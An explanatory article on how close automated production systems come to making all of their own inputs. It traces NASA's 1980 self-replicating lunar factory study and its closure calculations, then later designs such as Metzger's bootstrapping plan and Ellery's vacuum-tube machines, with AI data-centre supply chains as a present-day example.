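# Material closure: how far automated chip, energy and robot supply chains are from making all of their own inputs

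## What does it mean for a production system to make all of its own inputs?

A production system has material closure if it can use the raw matter available to it to make every material, part and machine that it consists of or uses up. The idea took its present form in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study on whether an automated factory on the Moon could build copies of itself. Anyone planning such a factory has to know what it could make on site and what would have to be sent from Earth. The same question applies to industries on Earth that import some of their inputs. A system's closure ratio is the share of its needs that it makes itself. This share can be measured by mass, number of part types or value, and the three results can differ widely.

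An AI data centre makes almost nothing that it runs on. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research group Epoch AI puts the cost of construction and IT equipment for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion, and says the site needs roughly as much power as the city of Seattle. The most important equipment is the GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, which arrive finished and, according to Fortune (2026), cost $25,000 to $40,000 each. One standard Nvidia design fits 72 of them in a rack about two metres tall, which runs so hot that it needs liquid cooling. The site's first power comes from gas turbines next to the buildings, and a connection to the Texas grid will follow. Other companies make the turbines, and still others make the transformers and switchgear. The research institute RAND warns in *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) that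 weak points in the supply of such equipment could hold back the power projects that AI depends on.

Repairs also need outside supplies, and at this scale they are constant. At current failure rates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, according to an estimate in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the interruptions in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Software often found the faulty servers and took them out of service automatically, but they still had to be repaired or replaced. *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many of those faults needed the vendor to repair them. In the cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 AI chips described in *SIGMA* (2025), the wait for outside servicing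 was the main limit on how soon a broken machine came back.

### Boundary and substrate

Each of those suppliers has suppliers of its own, so any statement about closure needs a boundary that separates the system from its outside inputs. For example, US factories met only 20 per cent of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025, and about half of its demand for the smaller ones that serve local distribution, according to RMI, an energy research institute. If the boundary is the Abilene site, closure in large transformers is zero. If it is the United States, closure is about a fifth, and if it is the whole world, closure is complete, because there is nowhere else to import from.

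A closure figure also depends on which product it describes. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, limestone and coal from Ford's own mines and quarries and turned out finished cars. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, Freitas and Merkle (2004) credit the complex with nearly 100 per cent closure in making and assembling car parts. A figure for the complex itself would also have to count its furnaces, presses and lathes, and whatever was needed to make them.

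Closure also depends on the substrate, the raw matter that a system starts from. A factory that needs copper would have far more trouble getting it on the Moon than beside a copper mine, because lunar soil is rich in silicon and iron but contains only traces of copper. The NASA team expressed this burden as an extraction ratio, the kilograms of raw substrate that a system must process to obtain one kilogram of finished output. Almost any system can look closed if its substrate is defined generously enough, as when a workshop that assembles tables from flat packs counts the flat packs as raw matter.

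### The kinds of closure

Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper from the NASA study, set out three requirements for closure. A system has matter closure if it can manipulate matter in every way needed to build itself. It has energy closure if it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to power the work, and information closure if it can direct and control every step.

A village smithy may depend on others for matter, energy or information. A smith who forges his own hammers and tongs but buys his bar iron still depends on others for matter. Charcoal from his own woodlot meets his energy needs until he buys an electric grinder, which charcoal can't run. He supplies his own information if he knows the trade well enough to work without telephoning a master smith at every step.

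Material closure concerns matter, but it also involves energy and information, because power plants and control computers are machines that something has to make. Freitas and Merkle take the thousands of self-copying internet viruses as proof that artificial systems can achieve full information closure, but this is weak evidence for factories. A virus copies only data, on computers that people built and keep running, whereas a factory's control system has to cope with worn tools and bad castings.

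For matter, the NASA team distinguished three types of closure. Qualitative closure means that a system can make every kind of item it needs, quantitative closure that it can make enough of each, and throughput closure that it can make each fast enough. A farmer who saves her own seed needs all three. She must save seed for every crop she plants, which rules out hybrid varieties that do not breed true. She must save enough to sow the whole field, and the seed must be ripe and dry by sowing time.

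To make all of its own inputs, a production system must make them as fast as it uses them. A factory may have machines that can make every type of bearing it uses, and any number of them given enough time, but it will still stop if its bearings wear out faster than those machines replace them.

### Partial closure and vitamin parts

A partially closed system can copy or maintain itself only while some vital input keeps arriving from outside. Engineers call the items it must import "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which people must eat because their bodies cannot make it. These parts are usually light and hard to make, such as the microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments that Freitas and Merkle mention. A system may also import some of its information, as when people on Earth steer a lunar factory by remote control.

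Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent by mass, but for factories that made particular products, such as solar cells, rather than factories that made more factories. George Friedman, an engineer and research director of the Space Studies Institute, calculated that at 96 per cent closure only 4 per cent of the mass has to be launched from Earth, a 25-fold reduction.

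Friedman also thought that people paid too little attention to the ratio between the weight of equipment and the weight of what it makes. Producing a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of machinery, so a young lunar factory would do far better to import the chips than the machinery. Freitas and Merkle quote him as placing microelectronics, for this reason, at "the top of everyone's list of 'vitamin parts'". Importing chips makes sense for a Moon base, but much less sense for a system whose whole purpose is computing, because chips are its main ingredient.

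A production system with full closure could still take in matter and energy from outside. One old objection to self-replicating machines holds that a truly isolated system could not copy itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. The objection is right for a system cut off from all matter and energy, with no stores of its own, because building ordered machinery uses up useful energy and gives off heat.

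A factory with full material closure is thermodynamically open, since it takes in ore and sunlight and releases heat and slag. It counts as closed because its own machines gather and process these flows without outside suppliers. In the lunar factory that Freitas and Zachary designed, robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the site and refill the pit with waste, while a roof of solar cells would provide power. The factory would build more robots and extend the roof as it grew. A factory can receive ore by lorry and still be closed if the lorry, its fuel and the mine's machinery all come from inside the system's boundary.

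### Von Neumann's sea of parts

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first serious account of a machine that copies itself, in lectures in 1948 and 1949. His kinematic machine floats in a sea of loose parts and carries its instructions on a memory tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throwing each back until it finds the one specified on the tape, which it adds to the growing copy. When the copy is complete, the machine duplicates its tape, gives the duplicate to the copy and switches the copy on.

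Sceptics had argued that such a machine would need a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Freitas and Merkle explain that the tape avoids this because the machine uses it twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy.

Von Neumann suggested that a machine able to build a copy of itself might need as few as eight kinds of part. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle, a welder and a cutter. A complete machine might contain hundreds of thousands or even millions of these parts. He set aside the question of energy, meaning to return to it, and never finished the design.

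Von Neumann also assumed that the parts were free and ready-made, and the NASA team saw the problem of closure as starting there. Something has to make the muscles and the welders, and the kinematic machine does not. The more elaborate the supplied parts are, the more manufacturing this assumption leaves out. Von Neumann recognized this, remarking that sufficiently complex parts would eliminate the problem of self-reproduction altogether. The NASA team's example was a robot that "reproduces" by pushing a fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete.

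Real factories fall somewhere along this scale. At a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc reopened in 1998, a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots. Freitas and Merkle call the plant's robots effectively self-replicating, "given parts", but making those parts takes most of the industrial economy. According to *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, most published designs for self-replicating systems have either assumed complex subsystems as raw material or started from natural raw matter and failed because of the resulting complexity.

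### The argument from existing industry

Industry as a whole already has closure, which suggests that closure from the ground up is possible. Friedman argued that all the factories in the United States, taken together, can clearly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" Freitas and Merkle accept this as an existence proof of full closure in materials and energy.

The argument is much stronger for the world as a whole than for a single country. A country that imports most of its large transformers has not shown that it can make everything its industry needs, even if it could learn to. Industry worldwide has made all of its own factories and machines from ores and fuels in the ground, and has made enough of everything, fast enough to replace what wore out and to grow. This does not show whether it could do so many times faster.

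Some critics reply that this economy would soon cease to exist without human reproduction to renew its workforce, so it does not prove that machines can sustain themselves. Freitas and Merkle answer that if medicine abolished ageing, an economy of people who had no children could continue indefinitely. They also argue that an economy that produces all of its own physical structure should be called self-replicating whether people or computers control it.

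The answer from medicine is weak because it depends on a treatment that doesn't exist, and it would remove the need for births but not for workers. The answer about control is better because material closure covers machines and parts, not people. Freitas and Zachary had already observed that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate".

Yet it understates the human role. Freitas and Merkle say elsewhere that a factory with all the tools needed to make itself, but with human operators, lacks only closure in process control. But operators also carry, fit, weld and mend. If they left, the factory would need machines for that work and would have to make those machines too. Operators also need food, so the farms that feed them should be counted as part of the system.

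Samuel Butler had dealt with the problem differently in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. Nobody denies that red clover can reproduce, he wrote, just because it needs the humble bee to do it; the bee is part of the clover's reproductive system. Butler widens the system's boundary to include the helper. That is a fair way to describe an economy that includes people, but it doesn't explain how clover would manage without bees, and the world's factories have never had to run without people.

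Their existence also doesn't show how small a closed system could be. When designers find a part that a factory cannot make, they add a machine to make it, and the new machine has parts of its own. According to Freitas and Zachary, this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part to produce it. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and the average is one half. Designers then add 500 kinds, 250, 125 and so on, and the total approaches 2,000. With an average of 0.9 it approaches 10,000, and with an average of one or more it grows without limit. The world economy shows that the list is finite, but that economy is enormous, and much of it makes things that no factory needs.

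Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. Their own lunar factory was to start from a 100-ton seed, or initial set of machines. They chose that figure partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much on the Moon.

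## How did NASA's 1980 study calculate material closure?

The study ran for ten weeks in the summer of 1980 at the University of Santa Clara in California. Freitas and Merkle report that its leaders had informally decided to avoid self-copying factories because the subject was so controversial. In the third week, Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, joined the discussions and insisted that somebody work on the subject. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen formed a new team to do so, alongside three teams planning other missions. The whole study took about 10,000 hours of work and cost less than $1 million.

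Frosch's interest dated from a 1979 NASA workshop, where one group compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, each starting with 100 tons of equipment. Equipment that made only solar cells would take 6,000 years, while equipment that first made more of itself would take less than 20. The shorter estimate depends on the equipment being able to make nearly all of itself from lunar material, so the new team had to work out whether a lunar factory could do that.

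### The 100-ton seed

The team designed two factories. The first is a complete factory that builds complete copies of itself. The second starts as a seed that lands on the Moon, unpacks and grows outwards. The NASA report gives detailed mass estimates for the second design, which has eight subsystems.

| Subsystem | Task | Estimated mass in the seed (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Radio stations by which mobile robots find their position | 1 |
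| Paving robots | Melt soil with focused sunlight to make floor slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, take waste back to the pit | 4.4 |
| Chemical sector | Extracts elements and makes process chemicals | 15–76 |
| Fabrication sector | Turns materials into parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly sector | Stores parts, builds machines and repairs them | 6–7 |
| Central computer | Controls the factory | 2.2 |
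| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

The seed would need a year to lay its floor and unpack, and would then cover a disc 120 metres across. After that it would make 100 tons of its own components every working year, so its replication time (T), the time it needs to make its own mass in new equipment, would be one year. The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would be idle during the lunar night. If the equipment doubled every working year after the first, output in the tenth working year would be 51,200 tons.

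Both the 100 tons and the one year were trial values. The team chose 100 tons partly because of what Apollo-type missions could land, and partly because some equipment was already close to the smallest size at which it would work well. For example, the design called for two acid plants of 1,250 kg each, and an adviser put the practical minimum at about 1,000 kg. The figure also fell between a 433-ton seed that Freitas had designed for an interstellar probe and estimates of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves. Frosch had used the 100-ton figure in speeches, and the team thought a definite number would make an unfamiliar idea easier to grasp.

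None of these reasons comes from a calculation of what a self-copying factory must contain. The mass estimates are a partial check, because the team sized the subsystems to produce 100 tons a year. If the subsystems had totaled 500 tons, the factory would have needed five years to copy itself. They totaled between 63 and 146 tons, and the team concluded that feasibility was "at least tentatively demonstrated". But the lower total does not include the electronics plant, which would weigh several tons, and none of these masses shows whether the factory could make every item in its own inventory.

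### From soil to a closure ratio

The team drew up a checklist to test whether the factory could assemble all of its machines, make all of their parts, extract all of the materials in those parts and mine the minerals that contain them. The list also covered whether the factory could transport, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything. The designers would go through the list three times, for qualitative, quantitative and throughput closure, adding machines to fill any gaps. Once the design closed, they would go through the list again to remove anything unnecessary. The team admitted that this procedure looked cumbersome, and it worked out closure curves only for the chemical elements.

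For each element, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. Suppose that a kilogram of finished product contains O_n kilograms of element n, and a kilogram of soil contains I_n kilograms of it. The chemical plant recovers only a fraction of what is there, E_n, so each kilogram of soil yields E_n × I_n kilograms of the element. The soil required per kilogram of product is the extraction ratio for that element:

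R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

The NASA team took the soil of the maria, the Moon's dark plains, to be 13.2 per cent iron but only 14.4 parts per million copper. It assumed that the plant would recover 93 per cent of every element. A machine that is half iron then needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machine to supply its iron. If the machine is also 1 per cent copper, it needs about 750 kg of soil per kilogram to supply the copper.

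The extraction ratio for the whole machine, R, depends on how the plant processes the soil. If it extracts only one element from each batch and discards the rest, it needs separate soil for every element, and R is the sum of all the R_n. If it extracts the elements one after another from the same batch, R is only the largest R_n, because the same soil supplies several elements. The 750 kg dug for copper, for example, also contains far more iron than the machine needs. The team assumed this second method, serial processing, because there would be every reason to use it in a lunar factory. One scarce element can therefore set R for an entire factory, even if each machine contains very little of it.

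The same formula can show how much of the product a factory could make from a limited amount of soil. The designers choose a value of R and compare it with the R_n of each element. If R is at least as large as R_n, the factory has all it needs of that element, which contributes its full share of the product's mass:

C_n = O_n

If R is smaller than R_n, the factory has only a fraction R/R_n of what it needs:

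C_n = O_n × R / R_n

The closure ratio by mass, C, is the sum of C_n for all the elements. It reaches 1, or 100 per cent, only when no element is short.

A product made of just two elements shows how this works. Let element A be 95 per cent of the product and 20 per cent of the soil, and let element B be 5 per cent of the product and 0.01 per cent of the soil. With 93 per cent recovery, the extraction ratios are:

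R_A = 0.95 / (0.93 × 0.20) ≈ 5.1

R_B = 0.05 / (0.93 × 0.0001) ≈ 538

If the factory processes 10 kg of soil per kilogram of product, it gets all the A it needs, which contributes 0.95. It gets very little B, which contributes 0.05 × 10/538, or about 0.001. Closure is therefore about 95 per cent. Processing ten times as much soil raises it only to about 96 per cent, and full closure requires about 538 kg of soil per kilogram of product.

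At R = 10, the factory has less than 2 per cent of the B that it needs. If B is the metal in the motor windings, the factory can wind the motors for only one machine in 54 without importing more metal. The closure ratio is still 95 per cent, because it is calculated by mass and B is a small share of the total.

### The closure curves

The team had no detailed design for the factory, so it applied the method to three assumed compositions. The first had 84 elements, in proportions that Freitas had worked out for his interstellar probe from US consumption of materials in 1972–76. The second had 28 elements and was based on US consumption in 1968, excluding fuels. The third had 18 elements and was the team's own estimate for the lunar factory.

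With average soil from the maria, full closure required an R of 2,984 for the 84 elements, 1,631 for the 28 and only 45 for the 18. Yet all three lists passed 90 per cent closure by mass at an R of between 2 and 14, because industrial products consist mostly of elements that are abundant on the Moon. For the 84-element mix, full closure takes at least 200 times as much soil as 90 per cent closure.

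The NASA team concluded that, unless full closure is essential, it may cost less to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth. If full closure is essential, the team recommended designing the factory to use only elements that are common in the soil and easy to extract.

*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), a later plan for starting industry in space, also favours partial closure at first, with chips coming from Earth. But it adds that a fast-growing space economy would soon need massive amounts of electronics and robotics from Earth unless it reached full closure. The growth figures in the 1980 study support this. A factory complex that makes 51,200 tons of equipment a year at 95 per cent closure has to import 2,560 tons a year, more than the weight of 25 seeds.

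The large values of R are much less certain than they look. Using 93 per cent recovery for every element simplified the arithmetic, but recovering that share of a metal present at a few parts per billion is much harder than recovering it for the iron in soil. If a plant could recover only 10 per cent of the scarcest element, R would be about nine times higher. The two longer lists also reflect everything that Americans consumed, from cars to packaging, and a factory that makes only more factories could do without some of it.

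### Why a high R means slow replication

Processing more soil takes more time or a larger chemical plant. At R = 40, the value the team chose for its detailed design, the seed has to process 4,000 tons of soil to make 100 tons of product. If the chemical plant stayed the same size, the seed would take about 41 years to copy itself at R = 1,631 and about 75 years at R = 2,984.

A larger chemical plant would process material faster but would also give the factory more to copy. From earlier designs, the team estimated that processing 4,000 tons a year would take 18 to 78 tons of plant, slightly more than in its summary of the seed. Such a plant can process roughly 50 to 220 times its own mass in a year. At R = 2,984, even a factory made entirely of chemical plant would therefore need about 14 to 58 years to copy itself. A bigger seed would take just as long, because there would be proportionately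 more to copy.

The NASA report's estimate for a factory that makes all 84 elements is even longer, at 100 to 1,000 years. One of Freitas's earlier designs, which would extract them from asteroid material, had an R of 26,800 and a replication time of 500 years. The team thought that leaving out the exotic elements could make replication up to a thousand times faster.

A design could also leave out too many elements. Several earlier designs for lunar processing plants extracted only about six elements and had an R of only 1.1 to 1.7, and the team did not expect them to exceed 60 to 90 per cent closure. A factory gets too little hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine if R is below about 10, and can't process the soil within a year if R is above about 100. The team chose 40 as a reasonable value in between.

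### Extending the list until it closed

The list of 18 elements comes from an appendix on the factory's chemistry. The team started with the materials that would visibly make up the factory: structural metals such as iron, aluminium, magnesium and titanium, building materials such as glass and cast basalt, magnetic iron, and silicon with traces of phosphorus and boron for electronics. It then asked what chemicals the factory would need to extract these materials, added them to the list, and asked the same about each addition.

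The team planned to dissolve the soil in hydrogen fluoride, so that was the first chemical on the list. The acid turns the metals into fluoride salts and removes the silicon as a gas. The team then added sodium, which reduces the salts to pure metal, and sodium hydroxide, because the factory would make its sodium by passing a current through molten sodium hydroxide. The factory would also need steam and ammonia to turn some of the fluorides into oxides for ceramics and glass.

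The factory needed only about 4 kg of boron a year, to adjust the electrical properties of its silicon, but producing even this amount required several other chemicals. Extracting the boron took sulphuric acid, recovering the sodium and sulphur afterwards took calcium chloride, and purifying the boron took chlorine. Both the chlorine and the fluorine for the hydrogen fluoride would come from the mineral apatite, which the factory would treat with more sulphuric acid. The list of materials then started to close, because new processes increasingly needed chemicals already on it. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral and 11 further process chemicals.

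The list is short because the team accepted some inferior methods. Chemical companies used platinum or vanadium compounds as catalysts to make sulphuric acid. Both metals are rare in lunar soil, so the team proposed iron oxide or powdered ceramic instead. For nitric acid, it proposed passing nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, which yields only 2.5 per cent nitric oxide even under ideal conditions. The factory would have no copper, tin or tungsten.

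The team wrote that it knew of no significant omissions. But the lasers it planned to use for finishing parts need helium, which is not among the 18 elements. Lunar soil contains enough helium for them, so this gap is easy to fill, but it shows how easily a list made this way can miss something. Boron was a more serious problem. The team's survey of lunar minerals included no source of it, so the team could not specify how to extract it until someone located it on the Moon.

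### The hydrogen budget

At R = 40, 4,000 tons of soil would supply far more iron, aluminium, silicon and oxygen than the seed needed. The team found only one critical element, hydrogen. Lunar soil contains about 50 parts per million of hydrogen, so a year's digging would yield 200 kg, all of which the team allotted.

| Use | Amount of chemical (kg) | Hydrogen required (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 700 | 77.9 |
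| Ammonia | 300 | 54.6 |
| Sulphuric acid | 1,000 | 20.4 |
| Silane, a silicon gas for making chips | 100 | 12.5 |
| Nitric acid | 600 | 9.5 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 190 | 9.5 |
| Phosphoric acid | 100 | 3.1 |
| Sodium hydroxide | 100 | 2.5 |
| Losses (5 per cent) | | 10.0 |
| Total | | 200.0 |

The NASA team warned that these figures were highly sensitive to its assumptions and that a major leak could seriously endanger the factory. The margin is thinner than the table suggests, because the 200 kg assumes that the plant recovers all the hydrogen in the soil. At the 93 per cent recovery that the team used for its closure curves, the supply would be 186 kg, too little for the planned uses even without leaks. The team's separate figure for soil from the maria, 54.8 parts per million, would raise the supply to 204 kg at the same recovery rate, so whether the budget balances depends on which soil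 average is used.

The allowance for losses also looks small. The factory would cast most of its parts in plaster moulds, which would hold 483 kg of the 700 kg of water, and it would break up and reuse all of the plaster every day. Those 483 kg of water contain about 54 kg of hydrogen. If the factory lost 1/2,000 of this hydrogen each day, losses from the moulds alone would use up the year's allowance.

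If hydrogen did run short, the team suggested redesigning the chemistry to use less, processing more soil, digging where the soil was richer in hydrogen, accepting a replication time of more than a year, or importing small amounts from Earth. Ice since discovered at the Moon's poles is a better source. Metzger (2017), in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, calls the discovery a game changer because the ice provides vast quantities of hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon. With ice in its substrate, the same factory could easily close its hydrogen budget. A factory on the maria would first have to fetch the ice, though, and make the vehicles to carry it.

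### From elements to parts

A factory that has every element it needs must still turn them into parts. A member of NASA's advisory council had wondered why nobody programmed a lathe to make another lathe. In a note printed with the NASA report, W. E. Bradley answered that a lathe can't do this without a lot of other equipment, such as a motor to drive it, a grinder to sharpen its tools and a way to make the cutting bits.

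To prove parts closure, the team would have had to list every type and size of part in the seed, down to the washers, and show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours even for the simplest system, more than the summer study had. It called a rigorous proof "beyond the scope of the present study" and offered a plausibility argument instead.

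The study team started with a general list of the parts found in machines on Earth, such as bolts, shafts, springs, wires, pipes and seals. It reasoned that if lunar machines consist of the same kinds of part, a factory that can make every kind can probably make itself. The team picked four of about 300 widely used manufacturing techniques. Plaster casting would produce most parts, mainly in aluminium. Vapour deposition, in which metal vapour settles on a surface, would produce thin aluminium sheet, and a laser would slice some of it into wire. Extrusion would produce basalt fibre to insulate the wire, and laser machining would cut, weld and finish parts as needed.

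The team also checked whether these processes would be fast enough. The average part weighs about 1 kg in an aircraft and perhaps 0.5 kg in a car. The team assumed a cautious 0.1 kg for the lunar factory, which means a 100-ton seed has roughly a million parts. To make them all in a year, the factory has to finish one about every 30 seconds. A casting robot that prepared moulds for 100 parts at a time would have about 52 minutes for each batch. The team also assumed that the factory would have about 1,000 copies of each part, and therefore only about 1,000 types, so the robot could keep a pattern for every type within reach.

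These rates seem achievable for simple castings. The claim that four processes can make every kind of part is much weaker, because a general list of parts groups easy cases with difficult ones. "Seal" covers both the washer in a tap and the seal on a pump that handles hydrogen fluoride. Seals, gaskets and hoses are usually rubber or plastic, which none of the four processes makes. The team's plan for the acid plant has 111 pipe junctions, each with at least one valve, a control mechanism and sensors. The plant also has to withstand an acid that attacks ordinary pipes and vessels. The claim excludes electronics, which the team treated separately.

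Lasers raise the same difficulty, since the factory would have to make those too. The team noted that a laser is accurate enough to finish the mirrors for another laser, and that the soil contains the gases a laser needs. But it acknowledged that it did not yet have a satisfactory answer to whether the factory could make and assemble all of a laser's parts.

The missing parts list also makes the calculation for the elements less reliable. O_n is an element's share of the finished factory's mass, which can't be known without knowing what the parts are and what each is made of. The team acknowledged that it could not produce a full element-by-element account of the factory either. Its R of 45 is therefore an extraction ratio based on an estimated composition, and a single part that needed a few kilograms of a rare metal could make it many times higher.

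The team proposed to settle such questions by experiment. In the first phase of its plan, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would then have to do the same. In the second phase, the robot would assemble other useful products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make the parts itself, including parts for its part-making machines. In the last, it would start from ores and soil. According to Freitas and Merkle, NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the plan after Frosch left in 1981. Von Tiesenhausen also proposed a further study of how to achieve closure, but apparently nothing came of it.

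## What closure have later designs for self-replicating machines reached?

The estimates of 90 to 96 per cent closure in Freitas and Merkle's 2004 survey are for space factories that would not copy themselves. Later designs for self-copying machines have either lower closure ratios or high ratios that cover only part of the system.

Freitas and Merkle found few later studies of closure. These focused mostly on whether a system could make each kind of material it needed, and less on quantities or anything other than materials. Some covered only networks of chemical reactions. One exception was the engineer Nam Suh's method of listing everything a factory has to do alongside the components that do it, so that designers can look for gaps.

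Even the 1980 lunar factory has no agreed closure figure. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, put it at only 80 per cent by mass, so a fifth of each new factory's mass would come from Earth. The 1980 team had no parts list to calculate a ratio for the whole factory.

Freitas and Merkle compare designing for closure to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, since every correction changes the count. In a 1956 article on "artificial living plants", the mathematician Edward Moore advised engineers to make the task easier by keeping the list of materials as short as possible and the processes as simple as possible.

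Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a similar design in *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems* (1995). Their colony of solar-powered machines would dig up ordinary desert soil, separate its elements in hot furnaces using carbon, and build more machines and solar panels. Nobody has built it. A desert is a better source of materials than the Moon in that the air supplies carbon, nitrogen and some water, but it is not much better for scarce metals. If the soil contains 30 parts per million of copper, a machine that is 1 per cent copper needs about 360 kg of soil per kilogram of machine, roughly half the lunar figure.

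### Importing the hardest parts

In *Near-Term Self-Replicating Probes* (2020), Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed a small space probe that would build copies of itself from local material but bring the microchips and other complex electronics from Earth. They estimated that it could replicate 70 per cent of its mass. The first probe would have to carry the other 30 per cent for every copy, so its stock of parts would limit how many could be built. Ten copies would need parts weighing as much as three whole probes.

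A 2026 lunar design by Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences would keep most of its imports in a central hub. The design calls for landing about 1,500 kg of equipment, including a small nuclear reactor, according to the Space Settlement Progress blog post *Bridging the Silicon Gap for Autonomous Lunar Manufacturing*. The hub would hold the computers and manufacturing tools, and would make simple 15 kg robots to dig and haul. These robots would have no microprocessors. The hub would write each robot's instructions on aluminium film, which the robot would read optically and follow using relays.

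In the best case, 95 per cent of a worker's mass would come from lunar material and 5 per cent from imported precision parts. The local share of the whole system depends heavily on what is counted. In one simulated run, the hub made nine workers with a combined mass of 135 kg. If the total includes the hub and everything else that landed, local material makes up only about 8 per cent of it. With 100 workers, it would make up nearly half. The hub can't make another hub, so the system as a whole does not replicate.

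The simulated plant yields 18.5 kg of iron a day but only 0.15 kg of potassium, which the workers' batteries need. When potassium runs short, the hub stops making workers and the iron piles up. In another run, Yordanov and Sotirov disabled the rover that rescues broken workers and made motors fail sooner. The hub still had power and had made six workers, but eventually none of them worked.

Imports on this scale are affordable only while the system is small. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) therefore planned to raise closure over several generations of equipment in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*. The first machines on the Moon would be sophisticated but too few to copy themselves. They would build a cruder second generation, something like the machinery of the 1700s, and each later generation would improve on the one before.

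The plan measures progress mainly by which electronics still come from Earth. The second generation imports complete boxes of electronics. The third makes its own circuit boards and housings but imports the chips. The fourth builds large equipment such as lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and the fifth makes chips. By the sixth, the industry makes everything locally. The plan measures closure across the whole lunar industry, so one laboratory can make chips for every other site.

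In the Metzger team's model, landing 12 tons over about 20 years produces 156 tons of equipment, while landing 41 tons to support faster manufacturing produces as much as 40,000 tons. Landing 3.4 times the mass therefore yields up to about 256 times the equipment, which shows how strongly exponential growth magnifies any error in the assumptions. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the technology and assumes that, after another couple of decades of progress, building lithography machines will be no harder for robots on the Moon than it is for people on Earth, where it is already difficult. Metzger later called the model simplistic and warned that it could be far too simple if hardware failed with nobody there to repair it.

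*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) is more cautious about settlements in space. It ranks opportunities for local production product by product and gives no single percentage for a whole settlement. Solar cells, reactors, electronics and the insides of batteries start as imports, and a long-term plan must also provide for replacing them.

### Ellery's short list of materials

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has tried to eliminate the difficult imports through design. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), he argues that a lunar machine can reach closure only by reducing the variety of its materials, parts and manufacturing processes. He calls the list of materials "demandite". In *Lunar Demandite*, he derives it from the subsystems of a typical robotic spacecraft, arguing that all space systems are variations on such a spacecraft. In slides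 for a NASA audience, he gives the number of basic materials as ten.

A spacecraft is an odd place to start, because it contains no smelter or acid tank. The factory needs materials for these as well, and chemicals to run them. But the exercise does show how many functions a few materials can cover. Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), listed substitutes like these:

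| Function | Usual materials on Earth | Lunar substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | Aluminium, steel, titanium, plastics, composites | Wrought iron, cast iron, steel |
| Wires and motor coils | Copper, aluminium, nickel | Nickel, and alloys of iron, nickel and cobalt |
| Motor magnets | Rare-earth permanent magnets | Electromagnets with silicon-steel cores |
| Electronics | Silicon chips | Vacuum tubes of nickel, tungsten, glass and an iron alloy |
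| Light sensors | Semiconductor junctions | Selenium |
| Lubricants | Hydrocarbon oils | Silicone oils |

The list is short, but some items on it are hard to find. The 1980 team did without tungsten, but Ellery needs it for vacuum tubes and cutting tools. Rock in the lunar highlands contains about 0.3 parts per million of tungsten. At the 93 per cent recovery that NASA assumed, a machine that was 0.1 per cent tungsten would have an extraction ratio of about 3,600, higher than that of NASA's 84-element factory.

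Ellery's solution is to mine the remains of metal asteroids that hit the Moon. These remains should also contain nickel, cobalt and selenium. He expects this to require drilling, and suggests a central mining service for all the self-copying machines. Each machine would then depend on metal from outside its boundary, even if the lunar system as a whole were closed.

### Motors, vacuum tubes and recycled acid

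Ellery treats the electric motor as the most important part, because lathes, drills, pumps, excavators and 3D printers are all arrangements of motors. His group's first prototype used wires that contract when heated. Its printed plastic parts had too much friction, and a metal version turned only about once a second because the wires heated and cooled slowly. The group went back to an ordinary motor design, with a core of thin steel layers separated by plastic.

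Printing that core was also difficult. To save money, the group printed all the steel layers as one piece, joined by struts, but the struts let stray currents flow through the core and waste energy. By 2017 the group had motors with cores of iron particles in plastic, and another motor with flat coils that it had made by photolithography. People still assembled the motors by hand. Ellery expected a working prototype of a self-copying printer within six years, but nobody has built a printer that makes all of its own parts.

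For electronics, Ellery ruled out chips because a chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 different processes. He would use vacuum tubes, the devices that controlled currents in early computers, and wire them into artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

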